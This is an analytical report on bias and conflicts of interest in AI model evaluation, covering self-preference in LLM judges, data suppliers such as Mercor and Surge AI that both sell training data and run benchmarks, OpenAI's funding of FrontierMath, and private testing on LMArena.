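The Elo ratings are based on the same votes, so they add no evidence. With GPT-4o as judge, the GPT-trained model leads by 7 points, which means it wins about 51 percent of comparisons. With Claude as judge, the Claude-trained model leads by 81 points and wins about 61 percent. Changing the judge shifted each model's rating by 44 points. For comparison, Bansal and Maini note that people boast about leads of 5 to 20 points on Chatbot Arena.

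### Why two judges are too few

Bansal and Maini thought the difference between 12.90 and 10.51 might mean that the two judges work differently or favour their own output to different degrees. It means neither. Each judge cast 803 votes (the paper does not account for the other two queries), so every vote that one model lost went to the other:

489 − 396 = (803 − 314) − (803 − 407) = 407 − 314 = 93

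The numerator must therefore be 93 in both formulas. The percentages differ only because 93 is a smaller share of the Claude-trained model's 885 total votes than of the other model's 721. With this formula, the judge that trained the less popular model will always look more biased.

Claude gave the Claude-trained model 11.6 points more support than GPT-4o did. This gap is very unlikely to be chance, since its standard error with this many votes is about 2.5 points. Repeating the training could still change the figure somewhat, because Bansal and Maini report only one model trained on each set of answers.

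But the gap does not reveal which judge is biased. Let t be the percentage of votes that a fair judge would give the Claude-trained model, c the amount by which Claude favours it, and g the amount by which GPT-4o favours its rival. Then

t + c = 60.90 and t − g = 49.32, so c + g = 11.58

The two judges' votes give only two observations, which are not enough to determine three unknowns: each judge's bias and t, the percentage of the time the Claude-trained model deserves to win. If t is 50, the two models are equally good and Claude is responsible for nearly all of the bias. If t is 55, each judge favors its own model by about six points. If t is 61, Claude is a fair judge and GPT-4o is biased. If t is 65, Claude is slightly harsh on the model it trained. The votes fit all of these cases equally well. The judges' similar Chatbot Arena ratings don't show which case is right, because two equally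 good chatbots may not be equally good at writing training answers for a small model.

GPT-4o's even split might also be partly noise. Language models used as judges have often preferred whichever answer they see first, which pushes their votes towards 50 percent each if the order varies at random. Bansal and Maini do not report showing each pair in both orders. A rerun today would have less of this noise. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that position bias has almost disappeared from this year's judges, although verbosity still swayed all five that it tested.

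To find out which judge is biased, one needs a reference from outside the experiment. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had one for these same two judges. Nine models answered 596 prompts, three trained annotators rated each of the 5,364 answers, and the models rated them too. The team then fitted a regression that, leaving out a term for the quality being rated, amounts to

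judge's score = leniency + β × human rating + γ (if the answer is its own) + λ (if it comes from the same model family)

For both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, γ and λ were positive, meaning that both judges scored their own answers and those of related models higher than the human ratings would predict. The effect was small, around 0.02 on a scale where most scores fell between 0.9 and 1, but it was about as large as the difference between the two models. This suggests that both judges in the simulation favoured their own side, though judging their own answers isn't quite the same as judging those of a model they have trained.

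The simulation is evidence that honest graders could bias a ranking. Neither experiment involved money, so they did not test the financial half of Bansal and Maini's argument.

### Later tests with more judges

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, ran a larger version with three judges. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and the team trained two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three judges then compared the trained models' answers on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions. The team's "preference leakage score" is algebraically the average of the two self-bias figures from Bansal and Maini's formula. On this measure, Bansal and Maini's result was 11.7 percent.

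| Pair of judges | Score with Mistral 7B | Score with Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues concluded that the problem is widespread. The last row deserves more attention than they gave it, because GPT-4o favoured its own model hardly any more than Llama did. Either most of the bias came from Gemini, or GPT-4o and Llama tend to rate answers similarly. In the second case, two data suppliers with similar standards could agree about each other's customers while both marking down the customers of a third, so their agreement would be weak evidence that either is fair.

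Several other results, mostly from the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, are relevant to what data suppliers sell. Training on written answers produced a score of 23.6 percent, compared with 5.2 percent for training on preference judgments. A supplier that mainly sells written answers may therefore have a bigger problem than one that sells preference judgments. The score rose with the share of the training data made up of a judge's answers, and it didn't clearly disappear below any particular share. It was lowest on mathematics and higher on questions with more than one good answer.

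Hiding the models' names, a common precaution, probably does not help much. The judges did about as well as chance at recognising answers from the models they had trained, yet they still preferred those answers. A small classifier built to identify the source was right 82.4 percent of the time, so the answers carried traces of their origin. After another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5 percent to 9.0 percent.

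Li and colleagues also compared GPT-4's verdicts with human verdicts on pairs of answers in which one came from a related model such as Vicuna. GPT-4's error rate in favour of the related model was 17.8 points higher than its error rate against it. Adjusting GPT-4's verdicts with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favor models from their own family, without training any model on a judge's answers. The team collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open models. A judge's preference for its own family over the others mostly reflects which family is best, and by that measure Qwen looked biased by 16 points and Yi not at all. The team instead measured how much better a family's answers did with their own judge than with the other three, and found Qwen and Yi equally biased, at 7.6 points.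 The average for all four families was 6.7 points, and it barely changed when the team controlled for human verdicts on a subset of the answers. Bansal and Maini's 93 votes come from the same kind of comparison, except that they had only one other judge, and it had trained the competing model.

Grading against a rubric reduces self-preference bias but doesn't eliminate it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on criteria that a computer program can check, such as whether an answer contains commas. Some judges were over 50 percent more likely to wrongly pass an answer that failed a criterion if the answer was their own. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, GPT-5 overscored itself by about 4 points out of 100 relative to a panel of judges. Judges showed much more bias when choosing between two answers, the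 method used in Bansal and Maini's simulation, than when grading against a rubric. The simulation may therefore overstate the problem for suppliers that grade with rubrics.

DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) found no such bias in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*. They trained two small models to coach dental hygiene students, using 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 examples written by Claude. If a Claude judge favours models trained on Claude's writing, its scores should rise relative to a GPT judge's as the number of examples grows. None of the seven measures showed this pattern for both models. But even the smallest training set had 1,000 examples, so the study would have missed a preference that had already reached full strength by that point. Also, no dental expert graded the answers.

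### What is known about human annotators

In the simulation, a single language model wrote all of a company's training answers and cast all of its votes, which may not represent a real workforce well. A real supplier has thousands of annotators, and many of their individual quirks should cancel out. But suppliers also write guidelines and review work so that annotators follow a common standard, and a model trained on their answers can learn that standard too.

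Human annotators leave traces that models can use. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) examined several language datasets and found that telling a model who wrote each example improved its predictions on all of them. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the OpenAI researchers agreed with each other about 60 percent of the time, much more often than they agreed with Scale's workers. Scale's workers may have shared a different standard, or they may have been less careful.

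*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* provides the best evidence that the effect is small. People who had written none of the training data ranked OpenAI's models similarly to the annotators who had. OpenAI also divided its annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of the annotators they were trained on 72.4 percent of the time, and the choices of the fifth group 69.6 percent of the time.

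That is reassuring about individual annotators, but less so about suppliers. All the annotators came through the same two vendors, so the comparison could not detect a preference shared by a vendor's whole workforce. Annotators also preferred the largest new model to GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons. A bias of two or three points would not matter with a gap that large, but it could decide first place on a close leaderboard.

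### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies had a real supplier's annotators train one model and then judge it against another supplier's. Such an experiment would need two suppliers whose annotators answer the same few thousand instructions. Researchers would train copies of one base model on each set of answers, several times over so that one lucky run could not decide the result. Four groups of people would then compare the models, with the names hidden and the order random:

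- annotators who wrote the first supplier's training answers
- their colleagues at the same company, who wrote none of them
- the second supplier's annotators
- experts who have never worked for either company

If the writers favour the first supplier's model more than their colleagues do, the supplier can fix this by keeping its writers and graders separate. If the colleagues also favour it more than the outside experts do, the bias comes from the company's shared standards, and separating writers and graders will not remove it. A test for prompt overlap would have the supplier's usual writers write half the questions and outsiders write the other half. If the supplier's model has a larger lead on the questions from the supplier's writers, the training data probably gave it an advantage.

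Detecting a five-point bias reliably would take about 1,600 comparisons per group, twice as many as each judge made in the simulation. A large supplier could probably afford this, judging by what Scale spent on its arithmetic study. The outside experts would have their own tastes, so the result would measure the supplier's disagreement with them, which is not quite the same as its error.

A cheaper way to test an existing leaderboard is to have outside experts regrade a random sample of the answers that the supplier's annotators have judged. Both groups would judge the same answers, so differences in quality between the models would largely cancel out. If the annotators were more generous than the experts to models from the developers that had bought the most data, the leaderboard would be biased in favour of customers. The test requires knowing how much data each developer bought, which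 a Financial Incentive Statement would have to disclose.

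## Mercor and Surge AI: benchmarks that resemble the training data for sale

Mercor publishes a benchmark called APEX-Agents and sells a set of training tasks called APEX Agents. Surge AI has trained models on material from two of its own benchmarks and published the improvements. Both companies advertise the kind of overlap between a supplier's training data and its tests that Bansal and Maini had to simulate.

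### The APEX benchmarks

In September 2025, Mercor began publishing the AI Productivity Index (APEX), a family of benchmarks that measure how well models do professional work. *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (Fennelly, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes the first benchmark, for which Mercor hired 76 professionals from firms such as Goldman Sachs and McKinsey to write 200 tasks in investment banking, consulting, law and primary care medicine. Each task would take an expert about three and a half hours. The professionals also wrote a rubric for each task, with 29 criteria on average, and a model's score is the percentage of criteria that its answer meets.

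A panel of three language models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, grades every criterion by majority vote. To check the panel, Mercor's experts graded Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers by hand, and the panel agreed with them on 89 percent of 5,818 criteria. The experts graded no other model's answers, so the figure doesn't measure whether the panel is harsher on some models than on others. Because the experts were Mercor's own, high agreement means that the panel applies Mercor's standard well, and another company's lawyers might have a different standard.

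Fennelly and colleagues checked whether the judges favoured their own answers. Gemini scored its own answers 5.4 points higher than the other two judges did, but it also scored models in general 6.1 points higher, so it showed no particular preference for its own.

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) presents a more realistic test. Teams of professionals spent five to ten days acting out a project, such as planning a wellness company's expansion abroad, and produced the emails, spreadsheets and slide decks a real one would. Mercor assembled 33 of these projects, with an average of 166 files each, and its experts wrote 480 tasks for AI agents to complete using the files. An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion in the rubric, usually about four. Google's Gemini 3 Flash came first with 24.0 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 second with 23.0 percent, but the difference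 was not statistically significant.

Gemini 3 Flash also judged the answers, including its own. This probably mattered little, because it matched human labels 98.5 percent of the time and wrongly passed only one of 84 criteria on its own answers.

Another design choice may have mattered more. While writing the tasks, the experts could try them on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and revise them to make them harder. Those three models scored 18.3, 18.4 and 18.4 percent, and the two models that beat them were outside that group. The two winners may simply be better. Grok 4, also outside the group, scored only 15.2 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash, one of the winners, used about eight times as many tokens as Gemini 3 Pro. Still, writing tasks to defeat particular models could lower those models' scores without anyone meaning to favour the others. In *Benchmarking methodology*, Mercor warns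 readers about this problem in a medical benchmark from OpenAI, which had selected examples that were hard for its own models, but Mercor's entry for APEX-Agents has no such warning.

Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* gives the scores of newer models. These were the top two on each of the main tests in November 2026:

| Benchmark | Tasks | First | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-1 (the original test, enlarged) | 400 | Gemini 4 Argon, 81.1% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 80.0% |
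| APEX-Agents | 240 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 84.2% | Gemini 4 Argon, 82.4% |
| APEX-SWE (software) | 200 | Claude Opus 5.5, 67.6% | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 66.4% |
| APEX-Accounting | 100 | Gemini 4 Argon, 71.5% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 70.7% |

In every row the gap is smaller than the margin of error.

The best APEX-Agents score rose from 24.0 to 84.2 percent in ten months, but it is hard to know how much of the rise reflects real improvement. *Introducing the APEX-agents benchmark* (Foody, Nitski and Vidgen, 2025) described a plan to publish 90 of 315 tasks. A month later, Mercor published the full set, by then 480 tasks, with rubrics and reference answers. Mercor now says that it keeps the full APEX task set private so that nobody can train on it, and it lists 240 tasks for APEX-Agents without explaining how they relate to the 480. If the 240 are new, the latest scores are not comparable with January's,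 and if they come from the 480, developers have had the answers since January.

### Training data under the same name

The catalogue in Mercor's *Off-the-shelf data* includes 2,620 tasks under the name APEX Agents, more than five times as many as the benchmark of that name had at launch. Of these, 1,950 are in finance, consulting and law, the benchmark's three fields. Mercor also licenses data named after APEX-SWE and APEX-Accounting.

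Other datasets in the catalogue are named after tests from outside organisations, such as Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp, an OpenAI test of web research. Mercor also ranks models on these tests, and describes them as "independently evaluated by Mercor". The self-review threat therefore extends to tests that Mercor did not write. A developer could buy 3,558 BrowseComp tasks from Mercor, train a model on them, and then have Mercor evaluate that model on BrowseComp.

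Mercor says on its sales page *Frontier data for frontier AI*, which also shows APEX scores, that its users include the top five AI labs and six of the "Mag 7", seven very large American technology companies. If so, most of the leading developers on its leaderboards are customers, and Mercor has little opportunity to favour customers over outsiders, at least near the top. It could still favour large customers over small ones, or large customers could score higher because they have bought more practice material. Readers cannot investigate either possibility because Mercor does not publish what each developer buys.

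Mercor is open about the connection between its model evaluation and training data businesses. Under the scores in its *APEX newsletter*, it asks, "Want to evaluate models or source training data?" It also advertises its datasets among the leaderboards and says the same expert network built both.

### From a low score to a sale

Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, told an interviewer when APEX launched that evaluation and training ultimately use "the same data type". Both need a task, the files that go with it and a rubric. Mercor can publish the resulting score, or a developer can use it as a training reward. Vidgen and colleagues note that, of their benchmark's measures, the percentage of criteria met is more informative for training because it rewards partial progress.

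A low score can therefore help sell data, especially when every developer's model does badly. The first developer whose model does well will have an improvement to announce, and Mercor has thousands of similar tasks for sale.

*Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026), which Mercor published in the month it released the full APEX-Agents benchmark, describes how training on Mercor's data improved a model's score on that benchmark. Mercor gave 874 tasks to Applied Compute, a company that trains models, which used them to train the open model GLM 4.6. None of the tasks, or the simulated projects they belonged to, appear in the benchmark. Before the training, GLM 4.6 passed 3.8 percent of the benchmark's tasks. Its pass rate then nearly doubled overall and tripled in law. The improvement was roughly proportional to the amount of training, and Foody, Vidgen and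 Robinson, who also helped write the APEX-Agents paper, expected more data to bring further gains.

A customer can therefore raise its APEX score without seeing any test items. Part of the improvement is probably real skill that clients would want. When asked whether a company's payments to shareholders complied with tax law, the original model accepted the documents without checking them and answered yes. The trained model read the relevant sections of the tax code, checked the arithmetic and found that one shareholder had received too much.

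Another part may come from learning how Mercor's experts grade. Fennelly and colleagues print part of a law rubric with 22 criteria. Three of them give credit for stating basic points of copyright law, such as that copyright initially belongs to the work's author. A model trained on hundreds of similar rubrics could learn to always state such basics. That would earn it nearly 14 points out of 100 on this task, though a senior lawyer might find the memo padded.

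Applied Compute could have helped separate the two explanations by testing its model on another company's legal benchmark, but Foody and colleagues report results only on APEX-Agents.

### What the APEX papers disclose

Both APEX papers identify their authors as Mercor staff, apart from three outside advisers on the first. But when explaining how they built and scored the benchmarks, neither team says which ranked developers buy data from Mercor.

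Fennelly and colleagues also say little about keeping test and training work apart. They promise to keep the 200 test tasks closed, but that does not prevent the people who wrote them from also producing training data. They report that Mercor gave priority to recruits with data-labelling experience. They also say that the law task they printed is not part of the test, although the same experts created it at the same time. Mercor may have wanted it only as an illustration, but it shows that the experts were also producing tasks that closely resemble the test questions.

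Fortune (2025) described Mercor's growth as a "flywheel of both data and demand", in which each client brings in more evaluators and each evaluator helps to refine more models. This is an efficient way to run a labour marketplace, but it makes it harder to keep the people who write tests from also doing training work.

### Surge AI's benchmarks

Surge has been writing tests for longer than Mercor has. According to Surge AI's *Blog*, the company produced the 8,500 arithmetic problems in GSM8k for OpenAI. Scale later imitated that set to measure contamination.

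Surge's most demanding test is Riemann-bench, a set of 25 problems that mathematicians had met in their own research and had often needed weeks to solve (Garre, Knutsen and colleagues, 2026, *RIEMANN-BENCH*). Surge accepted a problem only after two other experts had solved it from scratch without seeing the author's solution, a process that Garre and colleagues call double-blind verification. Every problem has one exact answer that a program can check, so the result does not depend on an annotator's taste. Of all Surge's benchmarks, this one is the least exposed to the self-review threat.

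Even so, the scores have changed a great deal. The table compares the scores in the April 2026 paper with those on Surge AI's *Riemann-bench* leaderboard six months later.

| Model | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 37.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 27.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3% | 8.0% |

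GPT-5.2 went from joint last to first. Surge AI explained in a note to its launch post that it had originally stopped each attempt after an hour, but later removed the limit and tested the models when they ran more reliably. Garre and colleagues had written that they imposed no artificial constraints on token budget, and that the gaps between models reflected mathematical reasoning, not "implementation bottlenecks". Different reasoning settings may explain part of the change, since the leaderboard lists GPT-5.2 at a very high setting and the paper doesn't specify one.

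Surge deserves credit for publishing the correction. The original scores, all below 10 percent, were a better advertisement for mathematical training data, but nothing suggests that Surge lowered them on purpose. Because the problems are private, an outsider could not have found the mistake by rerunning the test.

Surge's newer benchmarks depend more on professional judgment. In September 2026 it introduced DAYJOB, a series in which agents get realistic requests in complicated simulated workplaces. The tax edition has 50 workplaces, and editions for law and accounting followed in November and December. In the accounting edition, an agent has to investigate messy records, notice problems that nobody has pointed out and recognise when it should leave the books unchanged. Two good accountants could disagree about when to do that, so the grade depends partly on whose accountants wrote the test.

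ComplexConstraints, from June 2026, tests whether models can follow instructions that depend on one another or apply only in certain conditions. Surge also trained a small model on 1,000 of the benchmark's expert-written rubrics and reported gains of 10.1 points on MultiChallenge and 8.5 on AdvancedIF, calling both benchmarks external. MultiChallenge comes from Scale, a competitor, so the gain there is good evidence that the model learned something general. AdvancedIF is less external, because Surge helped Meta build it.

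In September 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 led ComplexConstraints but scored only 28 percent on Riemann-bench. This could mean that the model learned Surge's idea of instruction following from the data Meta bought, or simply that it is good at following instructions and poor at mathematics. The scores are consistent with both explanations. Surge has not protected every customer from a poor ranking. Microsoft commissioned human evaluations of its model MAI-Thinking-1 from Surge, and the model is last of the 44 entries on Riemann-bench.

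Surge's sales process for businesses is the same as Mercor's. Surge AI's *Frontier Data for Enterprise* lists the steps as "Evaluate", "Improve" and "Train", and the last includes creating tasks, rubrics and environments. To its credit, Surge tells customers that they can often make meaningful gains without changing the model.

### Surge's results in Anthropic's launch document

In June 2026, Anthropic cited two Surge benchmarks when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) that Mythos 5 scored 55.0 percent on Riemann-bench, compared with 34.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, but did not say whether Surge or Anthropic ran the test.

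The other benchmark, GDP.pdf, consists of 100 questions about long professional documents. Surge ran this one and gave Fable 5 a score of 29.8 percent, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 24.9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 16.7. Anthropic then ran the test itself and disclosed that it got lower scores and could not reproduce Surge's numbers. The two set-ups differed, including in how they handled very large files, so the discrepancy may not be due to an error by either company. But Anthropic published results from its own run only for Claude models, so only Surge's figures show Fable 5 ahead of the OpenAI and Google models.

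Anthropic identifies Surge only as the developer of the two benchmarks when it discusses them. In a separate passage on crowd workers, it says that it uses "data work platforms" but names none. Surge has written publicly about its work for Anthropic, in a 2023 post called *How Anthropic uses Surge AI to Train and Evaluate Claude* and a September 2026 post about recruiting researchers for an Anthropic study. Neither post establishes what Anthropic bought for Fable 5, and nothing suggests that Surge favoured the model. But readers of the benchmark results could not learn from Anthropic's two passages that the company grading Claude had also helped to train earlier versions of it.

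The citation was also valuable to Surge AI, which announced it in a post that ended by inviting other labs to have their models tested or commission benchmarks. Surge published a similar announcement a month later, when OpenAI cited GDP.pdf in its GPT-5.6 release.

### The two companies compared

| | Mercor | Surge AI |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Claims the top five AI labs, with no names or amounts beside the scores | Names Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft in posts, but not beside the scores |
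| Openness of tasks | Published 480 APEX-Agents tasks in January 2026; now keeps the full APEX set private | Keeps Riemann-bench private apart from a sample problem |
| Who runs the tests | Mercor, sometimes at a developer's request; anyone can run the open tasks | Surge, for developers who submit models; Anthropic also ran GDP.pdf |
| Stated conflict policy | None with the leaderboards or methodology | None with the Riemann-bench leaderboard or the account of its method |

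Mercor's release of the APEX-Agents tasks is the most useful thing either company has done for outside scrutiny, even if it weakened the benchmark as a test. Anyone can read the rubrics and object to them. Mercor staff have continued to post corrections and add reference answers on Hugging Face, a dataset-sharing site.

### What an outside run can check

Epoch AI lists APEX-Agents among the benchmarks on its website. Its write-up, *APEX-Agents*, describes Mercor's tasks, rubrics and judge but does not mention that Mercor sells training data.

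If an outsider such as Epoch runs a supplier's benchmark, the supplier no longer decides which version of a model to test, how long to let it work or whether to publish a disappointing score. An independent run of Riemann-bench without the time limit might have caught Surge's problem in April. But the outsider would still use the supplier's questions and rubrics, so if Mercor's lawyers reward a certain kind of memo, Epoch's scores would reflect that preference.

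Mercor reran the 124 public questions about large programs in Scale's SWE Atlas benchmark and found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash beat Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 53.5 percent to 50.3 percent. Mercor then wrote 50 more questions of the same kind, and Claude won on those by 44.7 percent to 36.7 percent. Chance could explain much of the reversal, since 50 questions is a small sample, and DeepSeek may have trained on Scale's public questions. But the two companies' experts may also prefer to ask about different things, which Mercor could not have discovered by rerunning Scale's questions alone.

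Mercor has written new questions to extend ten public benchmarks. A lower score on the new questions is not necessarily a sign of contamination, because they may differ in difficulty from the old ones. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 44.9 percent on Humanity's Last Exam and 70.7 percent on Mercor's additions, which are evidently easier. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 85.8 percent on MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about images, but only 61.3 percent on Mercor's additions, which may be harder.

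Other experts have to check the choice of tasks and rubrics. Vidgen and colleagues made a start by asking experts to complete 96 tasks from scratch that they had not worked on before. They found minor problems in 10 percent of these tasks, fixed them, and looked for the same problems in the rest. This is good practice, but these experts also worked for Mercor, so they might not have noticed a preference they shared with the writers.

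### The case for letting suppliers test models

Few other organisations could afford to build these tests. Mercor said its first 200 tasks cost more than $500,000, or about $2,500 each, and it had approved only 200 of the 300 that its experts started. For each research problem, Surge AI had to find two mathematicians able and willing to solve it without help. Surge argues, mostly correctly, that only people working at the frontier of a field can write questions that still challenge the best models.

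Suppliers also risk their reputations if a ranking proves false. Anthropic could not reproduce the GDP.pdf scores, which shows that a customer will sometimes check a supplier's work and publish the result. The results also do not appear to favour powerful partners. Mercor developed an engineering benchmark with Google, and Google's best model came fourth, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

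But a vendor's reputation protects readers only from errors that its customers would mind. A developer that buys APEX-style data and then scores higher on APEX has no reason to complain, even if half of the gain came from learning what kinds of answers Mercor's experts prefer. Mercor can show the higher score to its next customer. A competitor that bought nothing from Mercor might object, but according to Mercor, few leading developers are in that position.

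## Epoch AI and LMArena: test material that reached the developers being ranked

Scale, Mercor and Surge sold training data before they published rankings, whereas Epoch AI and LMArena started by measuring models and later supplied developers with material from their own tests. More is public about these two cases than about most data suppliers' contracts because both organisations answered their critics in writing.

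### OpenAI commissions FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. More than 60 mathematicians helped write it. Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024 and said that the models of the time solved less than 2 percent of the problems. News outlets reported that Epoch kept the problems unpublished so that AI companies could not train on them.

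Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published in January 2025, explains how OpenAI came to own problems in the benchmark. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot, Epoch then approached several possible funders, and OpenAI commissioned 300 problems. OpenAI owned them and could see the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch could test any developer's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI's competitors would therefore be ranked on a test that OpenAI owned and that they could not see without its permission.

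Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding. It asked before the November launch but received permission only ahead of 20 December, when OpenAI announced its o3 model with a FrontierMath score of about 25 percent. Epoch then acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper, but did not explain until January that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the answers.

Many of the mathematicians had not known either. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that most contributors seem to have believed the questions and answers would stay fully private and only Epoch would run the test. Epoch conceded that its contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and that it should have done so more systematically. This is the hardest part to excuse, because OpenAI's control over the announcement explains why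 the public heard late but not why Epoch left contributors uninformed. Some of them might have declined to write problems for an AI developer if they had known.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised on LessWrong for the lack of transparency and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. An unwritten promise is hard for outsiders to rely on, and OpenAI could keep this one and still use the problems in other ways. A developer can run several versions of a model on a test and release the one that does best, which raises the score without any training on the questions. The LessWrong post reported second-hand that OpenAI did use the problems for validation, which usually means testing and selecting model versions in this way.

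### Two scores for o3

In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of OpenAI's o3. It scored about 10 percent, compared with the 25 percent OpenAI had announced. Epoch used 290 problems, and OpenAI had probably used an earlier set of 180. With sets of that size, a 15-point gap is about four times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

Any of several innocent differences between the tests could explain a considerably lower score. The earlier problems may have been easier, and OpenAI may have let the model think for longer or given it better tools. The released o3 also differed from the model OpenAI tested in December, because OpenAI had adapted it for everyday use.

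The gap is poor evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. A model that had memorised the answers would probably still have known them when Epoch tested it. The low score in April therefore counts against memorisation, but only slightly, because the two models differed.

The holdout set was supposed to settle such questions. Epoch planned to give OpenAI the statements of 50 problems but not the solutions, and then compare a model's results on those 50 with its results on the rest. The idea is good, but OpenAI could in principle hire mathematicians to solve the 50 problems. The set is also small, so it could reveal wholesale memorisation but would miss a modest advantage. For a model that solves about a quarter of the problems, the difference between its scores on 50 held-out problems and 250 others has a standard error of nearly 7 points. The score on the 250 would have to be about 13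 points higher before chance became an unlikely explanation. The holdout set was also unfinished when OpenAI announced o3, so nobody could have used it to check the December score at the time.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both to the public without waiting to be asked. It kept working with OpenAI, which commissioned still harder problems. By 2026 FrontierMath had 300 problems in its first three tiers and 50 in a fourth. Only 12 are public. Epoch's published terms give OpenAI the solutions to about 250 of the original 300 problems and bar Epoch from giving them to OpenAI's competitors without permission. Our World in Data republishes the scores with a note telling readers that OpenAI funded the benchmark and that OpenAI's models are among those ranked.

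Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath, but the late disclosure was damaging anyway. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* put the funding and the record in one headline. In January 2025, Ericson and Rute (2025) discussed the affair in *Open open benchmarks*, on a forum for users of the proof language Lean. Ericson described the problems as "training data" to which OpenAI had gained early access. He proposed that members build benchmarks without confidentiality agreements, though he conceded that there was no money in it. Readers learned of Epoch's terms only after they saw o3's record score, so the result looked suspect whether or not it was honestly obtained. If Epoch had published the terms in November, readers could have weighed them before seeing the score. Some evaluators have since adopted disclosure rules that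 would cover a case like this.

### How LMArena turns votes into a ranking

LMArena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in April 2025. In 2026 it shortened its name to Arena, according to AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards*. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better answer before learning the models' names.

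Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a close relative of the Elo system. Each model i has a strength πᵢ, and the chance that model i beats model j is

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A program finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes at once, and the site converts them to a scale like Elo's. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the formula gives A's chances against C, even if voters never compared the two directly. But this only works if the votes behind each rating are a fair sample of how the model performs.

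*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that they were not. The team studied about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. The team began investigating after noticing that voters rarely saw one of Cohere's models.

They complained mainly about private testing. Developers could enter unreleased models under code names, see how each one scored, and release whichever they liked. The other models' scores never appeared. To count these hidden entries, the team collected comparisons from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. It attributed 27 to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on the separate image leaderboard. The team found none from academic laboratories. Models sometimes misreport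 who made them, so the counts are approximate.

Private testing also gave developers data. A developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every question visitors ask the model. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of all the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7 percent. The site also showed some models far more often than others. A Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34 percent of a day's comparisons, while a model from the start-up Reka appeared in at most 3.3 percent.

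Singh and colleagues counted 205 other models that the site had effectively retired by almost never including them in comparisons, although it officially listed only 47. This can distort the ratings of models that remain. Requests for code and requests in languages other than English have become more common, but a model last compared in 2024 keeps a rating based on that year's questions. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through, as the mix of tasks changed, reordered the whole ranking.

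### What the data is worth

To find out whether the data helps, the team trained three copies of a small Cohere model, with 0, 30 or 70 percent of the training examples taken from LMArena. It tested them on Arena-Hard, whose questions come from the site's users. GPT-4o compared their answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of training data from LMArena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
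|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112 percent, the paper's widely quoted figure. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues concluded that the training had taught the models to do well on LMArena and little else.

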